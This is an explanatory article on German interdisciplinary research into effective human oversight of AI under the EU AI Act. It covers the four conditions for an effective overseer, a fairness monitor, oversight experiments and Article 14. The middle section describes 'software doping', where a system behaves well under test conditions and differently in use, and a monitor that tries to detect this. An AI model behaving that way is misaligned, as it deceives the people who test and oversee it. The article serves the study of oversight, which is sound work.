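# Effective human oversight under the EU AI Act: the work of Sterz, Baum, Langer, Hermanns and colleagues

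## How did research on explainable AI lead to work on human oversight?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who can typically influence how the system operates or what effects it has. This definition follows *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper is the central text of a group of German computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers who have studied what makes such supervision effective since about 2023. The person assigned to the task is the overseer. The 2024 paper uses "oversight person" because a reviewer pointed to the connotations of "overseer" in the United States, but later papers use "overseer".

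The EU's 2024 AI Act also makes oversight a legal matter. It sets special requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit and education. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

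The German group came to human oversight through research on explainability, the property of an AI system that lets people understand how it works or why it gave an output. The field that studies this property is called explainable AI, or XAI. Explainability bears on oversight because the overseer may not understand the system. Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. This bias is most likely with a system that works well, since it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere.

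### Explanations and responsibility

Several members of the group had worked together in Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a project of Saarland University, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bayreuth that combined computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. The Volkswagen Foundation (VolkswagenStiftung), a German research funder, paid for it in two stages. The foundation's project entry *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* lists a planning grant of €149,900 for April to December 2019, and a second entry lists a full grant of €1,859,990 from 1 May 2021 to 31 May 2024. The full grant was part of a round of about €12 million for eight research alliances, according to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*, which names the philosopher Eva Schmidt, the psychologist Markus Langer and the computer scientist Holger Hermanns among the EIS researchers.

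EIS asked what explanations are good for. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) observed that XAI methods are supposed to satisfy "stakeholders' desiderata", meaning people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands, but that the literature often left unclear how they would do so. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists the five classes of stakeholders as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators.

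Their model centres on understanding. An XAI method supplies information about a system, the information gives a particular person in a particular context some understanding, and that understanding helps to achieve what the person wanted. Any of these steps can fail. A rejected loan applicant and the regulator who audits the lender need different things from the same credit model, and a list of weighted input features may not help either of them understand it. To judge an explanation method, evaluators therefore have to look beyond the explanations and check whether people understood the system and whether that understanding helped them get what they wanted.

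People want somebody to be able to answer for a decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a hiring case in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. He is plainly to blame. But if a fully automated system ranks April last, perhaps influenced by the same irrelevant facts, no person has excluded her, so it seems that no person is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap".

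Baum and colleagues want to close the responsibility gap partly for reasons of justice and partly because a person who can be blamed has a motive to take care. They argue that blaming whoever built or bought the system does not always close the gap, because nobody may have been able to foresee the discrimination. And if only the developer bears the blame, companies can keep using the system carelessly. So a person often has to make the particular decision, with the system only recommending.

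Giving the decision back to Herbert is not enough, though. Under the knowledge condition on moral responsibility, people are not to blame for what they could not know they were doing. If Herbert follows an opaque ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her. He therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation. On this argument, the best kind is a reason explanation, which gives the considerations that support the recommendation, much as a colleague would. This kind is best because Herbert and the system may disagree. If he thinks well of April but the system ranks her last, he cannot tell from the rank alone whether the system picked up something he missed or made a mistake, nor can he combine its information with his own. In *That wasn't me!*, a plain-language account of the argument, Schmidt concludes that recruiters who see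 the explanation and still follow the recommendation understand the moral significance of what they do, and that others can hold them accountable for it.

Researchers disagree about whether current tools can supply such reasons. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff rejects the view that XAI methods show a model's reasons for its classifications, and names Baum and colleagues among those who defend that view. The 2022 paper treats reason-giving AI as something still to be developed and ends with the practical obstacles. If Graff is right, current XAI methods will not give Herbert the reasons he needs, though the argument that he needs them can still stand.

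### The fairness monitor

Herbert makes decisions with a system's help, whereas an overseer has the slightly different job of catching the system's mistakes. The group's first detailed proposal for that job was a piece of software, presented in a preprint by Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) and then in a journal article, *Software doping analysis for human oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2024). A short version, *Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024), accompanied an invited talk at a symposium on software checking in Luxembourg in April 2024. *Taming the AI Monster* is by its own description "low in genuine originality", but it states the motive most directly: an overseer who cannot tell whether a decision was unfair cannot reliably intervene when it was.

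The idea came from the diesel emissions scandal. Carmakers had installed software that cleaned the exhaust properly under official test conditions but much less outside them. Computer scientists use the term "software doping" for hidden functions like this that work against the interests of users or society. One way to detect it is to drive slightly differently from what the test prescribes. If a tiny change in the driving produces a large change in the exhaust, that suggests doping. Biewer and colleagues applied the same test to systems that score people.

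Their example is a university that scores applicants to its doctoral programme in computer science. The scoring system, P, uses the rank of the applicant's last university, the grade point average and the result of a standardised test. An employee named Unica oversees P. She has to reject everyone who scores below a threshold without further review, unless she finds a problem with the score. She has to watch for unfairness in particular. Without help, she would have to check every case by hand, which is slow and error-prone and defeats the purpose of automating the scores.

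What counts as unfair here is that P treats similar people differently. An older definition, by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, makes this precise with two distance functions: dIn measures how far apart two applicants are, and dOut how far apart their scores are. The distance between the scores may never exceed a constant L times the distance between the applicants. Biewer and colleagues replace the constant with a function f, which can be strict over some distances and lenient over others. P is fair to a set I of actual applicants if, for every applicant i in I and every possible input i′,

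dOut(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(dIn(i, i′)).

The input i′ need not belong to a real person. If Unica compared applicants only with one another, she could discover that P had treated one of them unfairly only if someone with the right profile had also applied. Inventing a counterpart causes some false alarms, since the counterpart may be implausible. The designers accept this because a competent overseer will usually recognise an implausible counterpart, but she can do nothing about a case that never comes to her attention.

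There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the monitor searches for a counterexample by a method called probabilistic falsification. It works on a fairness score, f(dIn(i, i′)) − dOut(P(i), P(i′)), which is the permitted gap minus the actual gap. A negative score means that P has broken the condition. For each applicant the search runs as follows:

1. The monitor starts from the applicant's own data and proposes an altered, synthetic applicant.
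2. It runs P on the synthetic applicant and computes the fairness score of the pair.
3. If the score is lower than that of the previous candidate, the search continues from the new one. If it is higher, the search still moves there with a certain probability, which shrinks as the score gets worse for the search. These occasional backward steps keep it from getting stuck.
4. When the time runs out, the monitor returns the lowest score it has found and the synthetic applicant that produced it.

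The method does not need access to the internals of P. A negative score proves a violation of the chosen condition, but a positive score does not rule one out, because the search may have run out of time before it found a counterexample.

An appendix to the article gives a small numerical example, using a hiring system instead of the university's. Applicants receive marks between 0 and 1 for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills, and each mark contributes up to 0.2 to an overall score. John has 0.5 in the first four and 0.2 in skills. Synclair, a possibly synthetic applicant, has the same marks except for 0.13 in skills. The system's score jumps sharply between those two skill marks, so John scores 0.67 and Synclair 0.49, a gap of 0.18. The distance d between the two applicants is the square root of 0.07²/5, or about 0.0313. For distances of this size, the appendix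 sets f(d) = 0.001 + 4d, which permits a gap of about 0.126. The fairness score is therefore 0.126 − 0.18, or about −0.054, which would justify an alarm from the monitor.

The same pair would pass under the older definition. The hiring system here is a variant of another one in the appendix, whose skill score has only a small jump. The appendix assumes that the small jump is harmless, and the constant L must be at least 6.7 to allow it. With L at 6.7, the older definition permits a gap of 0.21 (6.7 times 0.0313), which is more than the actual gap of 0.18. The function f can permit the small jump and still forbid the large one. This flexibility also makes the verdict depend on whoever chooses f and the distances. Biewer and colleagues admit that there is no default choice and that the numbers in the appendix are for illustration only.

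Unica sees three things for each applicant: P's score, the fairness score, and the synthetic counterpart with its score. The monitor first divides the fairness score by the permitted gap so results are comparable across cases. Fair outputs then lie between 0 and 1, and negative values show how far the gap exceeds the limit. John's case in the appendix comes to about −0.43, meaning the gap was 1.43 times as large as allowed.

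In the university example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. The first, Alexa, has a low score and faces rejection. Her counterpart differs only in having attended the university ranked one place below hers, yet he scores well above the threshold. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not the case at the other university. The second applicant, also called John, has an average score, while his counterpart scores much lower. Unica finds a poor test result and a notorious online university in John's file and rejects him. The third, Eugene, has a top score that looks too high, but he would have remained under consideration anyway.

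The opposite outcomes for Alexa and John show how much the monitor leaves to the overseer. Because the condition is symmetrical, a violation shows that two scores do not fit together, but not which one is wrong. A violation is also not necessarily discrimination, since there can be a good reason to treat two similar people differently. Unica has to make these judgments herself, and in Alexa's case she also had to find a fact about the universities that was not in the data. The monitor also cannot detect unfairness towards whole groups, or unfairness that enters before or after P runs. Biewer and colleagues call this a toy example and planned user studies in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. They argue that the monitor should help overseers, but the article reports no test with overseers.

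### Explanations and wrong advice

Earlier research gave reason to be cautious about what such help can do. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) reported an online experiment from August 2019 with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants for patients in 17 written scenarios, five of which came without advice. The other twelve showed a recommendation presented as the output of a machine-learning model. The researchers had constructed these recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation, some with an empty one, some with four features of the patient's history that had supposedly driven the prediction, and some with experts' rules of thumb for prescribing. Five experienced specialists had rated the possible drugs for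 each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Without advice the clinicians scored 0.357 on average, while the recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. Correct advice raised the clinicians' score to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. Their lowest score, 0.262, came when wrong advice was accompanied by the list of patient features, but the study did not establish a difference between this and the 0.298 they scored when wrong advice came without any explanation. None of the explanations reliably protected the clinicians from bad advice or helped them benefit from good advice.

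The experiment used short, fixed explanations of simulated advice, years before clinicians could question a language model about its answer, so its figures may not apply to current systems, but the concern remains. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites the experiment against the assumption that explainable AI improves oversight. It argues that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases and can leave its limits hidden in unusual ones, where an overseer matters most.

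EDPS also reports experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, published in 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A better explanation might help people who cannot recognise an unfair recommendation, but it would do little for those who recognise one and have other priorities.

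Sterz and colleagues therefore give explainability a smaller role. It can improve the overseer's knowledge, but they argue that effective oversight also requires the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions.

### How far the oversight work is an EIS product

EIS announced the 2021 paper as a "collaborative EIS-paper" (Explainable Intelligent Systems, 2021). Three of the 2024 oversight paper's seven authors, Baum, Hermanns and Langer, had co-written the 2021 paper. The oversight paper's acknowledgements list three sources of funding: the EIS grants; a German Research Foundation grant for CPEC, a research centre on understandable software; and money from the European Regional Development Fund and the state of Saarland for CERTAIN, a centre for trusted AI. The software doping article lists the same three sources and a European Interreg project.

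The legal expertise came largely from outside EIS. Two of the oversight paper's authors, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg and Philip Meinel, worked at the law institute of TU Dresden, which was not an EIS partner. Two other lawyers, Sven Hetmank and Franz Lehr, had co-written the software doping article from Dresden, and Sterz and colleagues thank both for their part in the earlier work on which the oversight paper builds. EIS paid for some of the oversight research and provided some of its authors and much of its starting point. Its full grant ran out on 31 May 2024, three days before the conference at which the oversight paper appeared.

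## When is human oversight effective?

Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by how well it achieves its purpose. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, which is also the aim that Article 14 of the AI Act gives it. They mention other possible purposes, such as accuracy, trust or human autonomy, and see no obvious conflict with their own choice. In their account, a person can reliably reduce a risk only if there is an action that would avert it. The overseer also has to know that the risk exists and which action would help, be able to carry out that action, and want to do so.

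Under these requirements, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient causal difference to the system or its effects. What counts as sufficient depends on the case. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls. Someone who oversees a system that recommends applicants to a university's admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the recommendation and report problems to the provider. An overseer who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does one who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a decision that nobody in the workplace acts on. An option can be unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, and still give the overseer causal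 power.

Overseers have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. Sometimes they also need social or cultural knowledge, as Unica did when she looked into Alexa's university. They can be unsure or even ignorant about some things as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

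Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any course of action open to her and then follow through. Drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can the job itself. For example, an overseer lacks self-control if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Quick reactions are compatible with self-control. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when an overseer sees that a robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They concede in a footnote that one could deny this is a decision, and that the definition would then need loosening.

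An overseer has fitting intentions for the role when they want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. A lack of motivation or a conflict of interest can interfere with these intentions. In the paper's worst case, a racist oversees an admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer is more dangerous if he has a working override, understands exactly what he is doing and has full self-control.

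Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep the knowledge and self-control she needs, and to use her power well. They do not count it as a fifth condition because it largely repeats the other four. A competent person, roughly speaking, knows what to do and is able to do it.

### One case, four failures

Suppose Mara supervises twelve driverless taxis from a control room. One is heading for a flooded underpass, and its software has misclassified the water as wet road. Mara sees the water on the camera feed and knows that a stop command will halt the taxi at the kerb. She sends the command, and the taxi stops.

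If the connection lags by ten seconds, Mara's command arrives when the taxi is already in the water. Her button lights up as usual, but it is a pseudo-option, and she lacks causal power. If the connection works but the picture is too dark to show the water, her button works too, but she sees no reason to press it because she lacks epistemic access.

Self-control is harder to remove without also removing another condition. After six uneventful hours, Mara may stare at the screen without taking anything in, but then she also does not know about the flood. This fits the view of Sterz and colleagues that the other two conditions often depend on self-control. Mara would lack only self-control if she saw the flood, knew what to do and froze in panic.

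Finally, suppose the company pays a bonus for every shift without a stop. Mara sees the water and could halt the taxi, but she gambles that it will get through. Her intentions do not fit her role. An overseer who halted the whole fleet at every puddle would also fail this condition, because she would give no weight to the passengers' interest in arriving.

Separating the conditions is useful in practice because each failure needs a different remedy. The taxi ends up in the water every time, but preventing it could take a faster connection, a better camera, drills or shorter shifts, or a different bonus scheme.

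### Responsibility plus fitting intentions

The paper condenses the account into a formula: "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The plus sign means "and". Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. The formula then follows by substitution:

- Effective = causal power and epistemic access and self-control and fitting intentions.
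- Responsible = causal power and epistemic access and self-control.
- Therefore, effective = responsible and fitting intentions.

The racist overseer is responsible but not effective. Mara with the lagging connection is neither, and blaming her for the accident would make her a scapegoat. The formula is attractive because whatever makes an overseer useful also makes it fair to hold her responsible. But it adds nothing to the definitions, and it is only as sound as the definition of responsibility.

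That definition draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), according to which most analyses share "at least" three conditions: a causal connection, knowledge and freedom to act. Sterz and colleagues replace "at least" with "if and only if", which makes these conditions sufficient. This fits with *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the same encyclopedia, which reports that philosophers usually regard control and knowledge as jointly sufficient. But philosophers disagree about what control and knowledge involve, and some of these disagreements affect the definition.

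One problem concerns ignorance that is a person's own fault. Suppose Mara threw away, unread, the bulletin that explains what flooding looks like on the camera feed, and then fails to recognise a flood. Under the 2024 definition, she lacks epistemic access and so is not responsible for the accident, yet philosophers widely hold that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are to blame for it. Tracing her responsibility back to the moment she threw the bulletin away could fix the definition, but the formula would then give the wrong result. If Mara has since become conscientious, she is responsible for the accident and has fitting intentions, so the formula would count her oversight as effective even though she still cannot recognise a flood.

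Philosophers also dispute whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, Jones does something that Black wants him to do. Black would have forced him if he had wavered, but Jones acts on his own and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics doubt that the example rules out alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. If Frankfurt is right, responsibility does not require a free choice among courses of action. Sterz and colleagues may be able to accept this, because a footnote ties their self-control condition to "guidance control", a notion that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza designed to work without alternatives. But an overseer does need alternatives. If the taxi would drive on whatever Mara did, she could not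 reduce the risk, even if she were responsible for clearing it to continue.

Baum and Langer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, have since used a different notion of responsibility for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a researcher whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She cannot foresee or control each one, so a theory of responsibility that required this would leave a responsibility gap. They propose "strict moral answerability", under which the researcher owes an explanation for harms of the kind her role obliges her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question. This notion does not fit the 2024 formula, since a person can be answerable for a harm that she could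 neither foresee nor stop.

### What helps and what hinders

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that usually help or hinder oversight. Five are in the design of the system, six in the person and five in the working environment. They do not consider the list complete. In the table, a plus sign marks a factor that usually supports the condition, and a minus sign marks one that usually undermines it.

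| Group | Factor | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design | Intervention options | + | | | |
| | System adaptability | + | + | | |
| | System understandability | | + | | |
| | Interpretability of inputs and outputs | | + | | |
| | Preselection of outputs to review | | + | | |
| Individual | Training | + | + | + | + |
| | Domain expertise | + | + | | |
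| | Conscientiousness | | + | + | + |
| | Exhaustion | | − | − | − |
| | Motivation | | + | + | + |
| | Automation bias | | − | − | − |
| Environment | Adequate job design | | + | + | + |
| | Role conflicts | | | | − |
| | Independent thinking | | + | | |
| | Accountability | | + | + | + or − |
| | Time pressure | − | − | | |

System understandability covers explanations of outputs, what-if analyses and log files. It helps only with epistemic access. Mara could learn from an explanation that the taxi has misclassified a flood as wet road, but the explanation would not speed up her connection or change the bonus scheme.

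Role conflict affects only the overseer's intentions. A human resources manager may use a ranking system to find the best candidates and also be responsible for correcting its unfairness. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable, his two duties conflict. He may see the unfairness and have the power to act, but still leave the ranking unchanged because his other duty is to find the best candidates.

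Accountability, here the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, can strengthen or weaken oversight. An overseer who expects questions may pay closer attention and take her duties more seriously. But if she has to file a report whenever she overrides the system, and cannot put her doubts into words, she may let a bad output stand. The problem in this example seems to be that she has to justify overriding the system but not accepting its output.

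Time pressure usually reduces an overseer's knowledge first, because someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not work out what is wrong. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because the overseer cannot press a working override button in the split second it is available.

The table lists no technical feature that supports self-control or fitting intentions, but later work involving Langer suggests that some might. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded,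 a meaningful contribution of their own and exchange with other overseers, and they designed interfaces to meet these needs. The workshops make it plausible that a system's design affects whether people care about overseeing it, though they do not show that such interfaces improve oversight.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that a factor can affect different conditions in different contexts, and that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research. The mapping is still provisional. For example, the text links exhaustion to self-control and epistemic access, but the table also links it to fitting intentions, without explanation.

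### Objections to the definition

The definition could be called circular because it relies on the word "sufficient". If an overseer has sufficient knowledge when she knows enough to reduce the risk, and is effective when she has what she needs to reduce it, then the definition seems to say that she can reduce the risk when she is able to reduce it. "Sufficient" causal power and "fitting" intentions raise the same problem.

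Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is deliberate. Overseeing a grading system requires different knowledge and controls from overseeing a factory robot, so a fixed threshold would be wrong in almost every context. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree. An overseer counts as effective if she is effective enough for her context, and they leave open how much is enough. They list the abstractness of their conditions among the paper's limitations and recommend that task experts and interdisciplinary teams apply the conditions to complex cases.

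This answers part of the charge, since the definition does rule some things out, such as treating a stop button as enough by itself. But nobody can use it to settle a disputed case without a threshold that is independent of how the case turned out. If investigators decide after an accident that Mara must have known too little because she failed to prevent it, the definition becomes circular. They could avoid this by fixing in advance what share of floods an overseer must recognise on the feed, and then testing her. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of empirical testing with simple checklists.

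A person can meet all four conditions and still fail. Mara may stop the taxi at once, for good reasons, and a lorry may then run into it from behind. The 2024 argument mainly shows that the conditions are necessary, since people can usually reduce risks reliably *only if* they meet them. The definition also makes them sufficient for effectiveness. This is defensible if "effective" describes an overseer who is well placed to reduce risks, but not if it means that the harm did not happen. The paper's conclusion fits the first reading, as it calls such a person "generally suitable" for the task, much as a good doctor is still a good doctor when a patient dies. Baum, Kiener and colleagues explicitly address the corresponding case for AI agents, in which a person gives an agent reasonable instructions and supervises it conscientiously, but harm occurs anyway.

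The 2024 definition is harder to apply to teams because it describes one person, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that several people can oversee a system together. Suppose Mara watches the feeds but has no authority to stop a taxi, while her supervisor has the authority but does not watch. Neither is effective by the definition, although together they may stop the taxi if they can talk to each other quickly. Conversely, two overseers may each meet every condition but assume that the other will act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) worked through a hiring case and found a risk of this kind between two formally appointed overseers.

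For Sterz and colleagues, the overseer and the deployer share responsibility for a risk if both have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. They leave out the responsibility of the group itself "for reasons of simplicity" and say that their definition could be adapted. The adapted definition would have to cover communication and the division of tasks, which none of the four conditions mentions. These matter in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up on accident reports all played a part, and an operator had grown used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages. Making that operator a better overseer would have addressed only some of these problems.

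Sterz and colleagues also admit that they say little about what counts as human oversight. Their conditions could apply to many other roles in building and running AI systems, so the conditions can help to judge whether oversight is effective but not whether an activity is oversight.

### The overseer's situation and the harm prevented

The four conditions describe the overseer's situation, so an employer can check them and see what to fix before anything goes wrong. But the employer cannot tell from them how much harm the overseer prevents. Gaube and colleagues instead assess effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is closer to what the public wants from oversight, though a low number of accidents may be due to luck or to a system that rarely fails.

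An experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), reported in *Don't blame me*, shows how far the two standards can diverge. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each situation, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI assistant blocked actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The correct action remained available in the first nine situations. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

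People with a single available action made the most accurate decisions and felt the least responsible for the crash. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy or felt responsibility between two, four and six actions. The single-action arrangement avoided the most crashes, but it hardly counts as oversight under the four conditions, because the only alternative to obeying the assistant was to reject every action, which could not save the drone. The good results came from the assistant, and a person with one option could not have corrected it if it had been wrong.

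The experiment did not test that situation, since the assistant never blocked the correct action. It also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and the participants were not trained overseers. But accuracy improved only when the human had no meaningful choice left, so the researchers, who include Sterz and Langer, ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

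## What does Article 14 require, and how well does it match the four conditions?

The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, even those that people turn out to oversee badly. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, while Article 26(2) governs whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in 2026.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

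Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim of this oversight, under Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build a safeguard into the system, such as a stop button, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of rejected applications. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

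Article 14(4) is more specific. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system advises people who make decisions;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
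- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

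Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". If Unica's university buys its scoring system, the seller must make it possible to override a score. The university must then choose a competent overseer, train her and let her use the override.

### The match with the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues compared these provisions with their four conditions, using the text the European Parliament approved shortly before the Act became law. The table shows their mapping.

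| Provision | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) Understand and monitor | | + | | |
| 14(4)(b) Automation bias | | + | + | possibly |
| 14(4)(c) Interpret output | | + | | |
| 14(4)(d) Override | + | | + | |
| 14(4)(e) Intervene or stop | + | | + | |
| 26(2) Competence, training, authority, support | + | + | | |

The Act covers knowledge and power fairly well. The word "authority" in Article 26(2) matters because an override is useless if the overseer's boss forbids it. The EDPS TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes such a case in Polish job centres, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

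Article 14 matches the self-control condition less closely than the table suggests. Points (d) and (e) count towards it because the overseer must be able to decide against the system, but an override button does not keep the overseer alert. The deployer controls how long the shifts are and how dull the work is, and only the words "necessary support" in Article 26(2) seem to cover these factors.

Article 14 has almost nothing on fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law is concerned with what people do, and they find only two indirect links to intentions. Automation bias can turn into carelessness, which affects what an overseer wants, and the Act's heavy fines encourage compliance. But the fines fall on providers and deployers, so they influence an employed overseer only through her employer, who may want the system's output to stand.

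The racist who oversees an admissions system could therefore meet the requirements of Articles 14 and 26(2). He may understand the software, have a working override and be authorised to use it. Discrimination law forbids what he does, but those articles do not clearly disqualify him from the role unless a court reads "competence" to include impartiality.

A law can address people's motives without having to establish what they are. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids employers to penalise data protection officers for doing their job or to give them other duties that conflict with it. Article 26(2) of the AI Act has no such rule, so an employer could assign oversight of a hiring system to the manager who is under pressure to fill the posts.

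### Weaknesses in the drafting

Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list in Article 14(4) for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. The only psychological problem on the list is automation bias, although hindsight bias, overconfidence, exhaustion and lack of motivation can also undermine oversight.

Point (c) covers the system's output, but no point mentions its input. Unica's judgment about Alexa depended on an input (the rank of her university) and on knowing who studied there. Point (a) might fill this gap, since it is hard to know a system's limitations without knowing what goes into it. Article 26(4) requires deployers who control the input data to make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative, but this does not ensure that the overseer understands it.

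The vagueness would matter less if technical standards filled in the details. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request, and if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight measures were effective under Article 14(1). Sterz and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) gives the standards bodies too little guidance on what "effective" means, so courts may find their standards insufficient.

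Article 14 does not define effective oversight, so Sterz and colleagues offer their own definition. A court could use its four conditions to assess an overseer, but they concede that the definition is abstract and vague too.

### The duty to remain aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine point (b) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The duty to raise awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, who controls the interface and instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers plausibly have this duty too, although Article 26(2) does not mention the bias.

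Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the duty just by warning about automation bias in the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning may change nothing. They also think the Act should go beyond awareness, since a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Overseers can also become too suspicious and reject sound outputs, which may harm the people concerned. The Act names only over-reliance, and Laux and Ruschemeier take this as a sign that it puts human autonomy first.

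Breaches would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision is not enough to show that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine working conditions or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

An expert would also need to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider says every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Yet the overseer may judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on statistics. If she lets the result stand, it is unclear whether she made a mistake, let alone a biased one.

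Some systems in sensitive areas such as education are exempt from Article 14. Under Article 6(3), such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The provider itself judges whether its system qualifies. If people then rely too much on an exempt system, it can shape decisions without Article 14 applying.

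Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best method, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

### Does approving every decision count as oversight?

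The 2024 paper left open what counts as oversight, and its co-author Baum has since taken up that question with Laux. Their paper, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), defines the common phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, so the process cannot produce a decision without her. A person on the loop has a corrective role. The process produces decisions by default, but she can prevent, change or override them.

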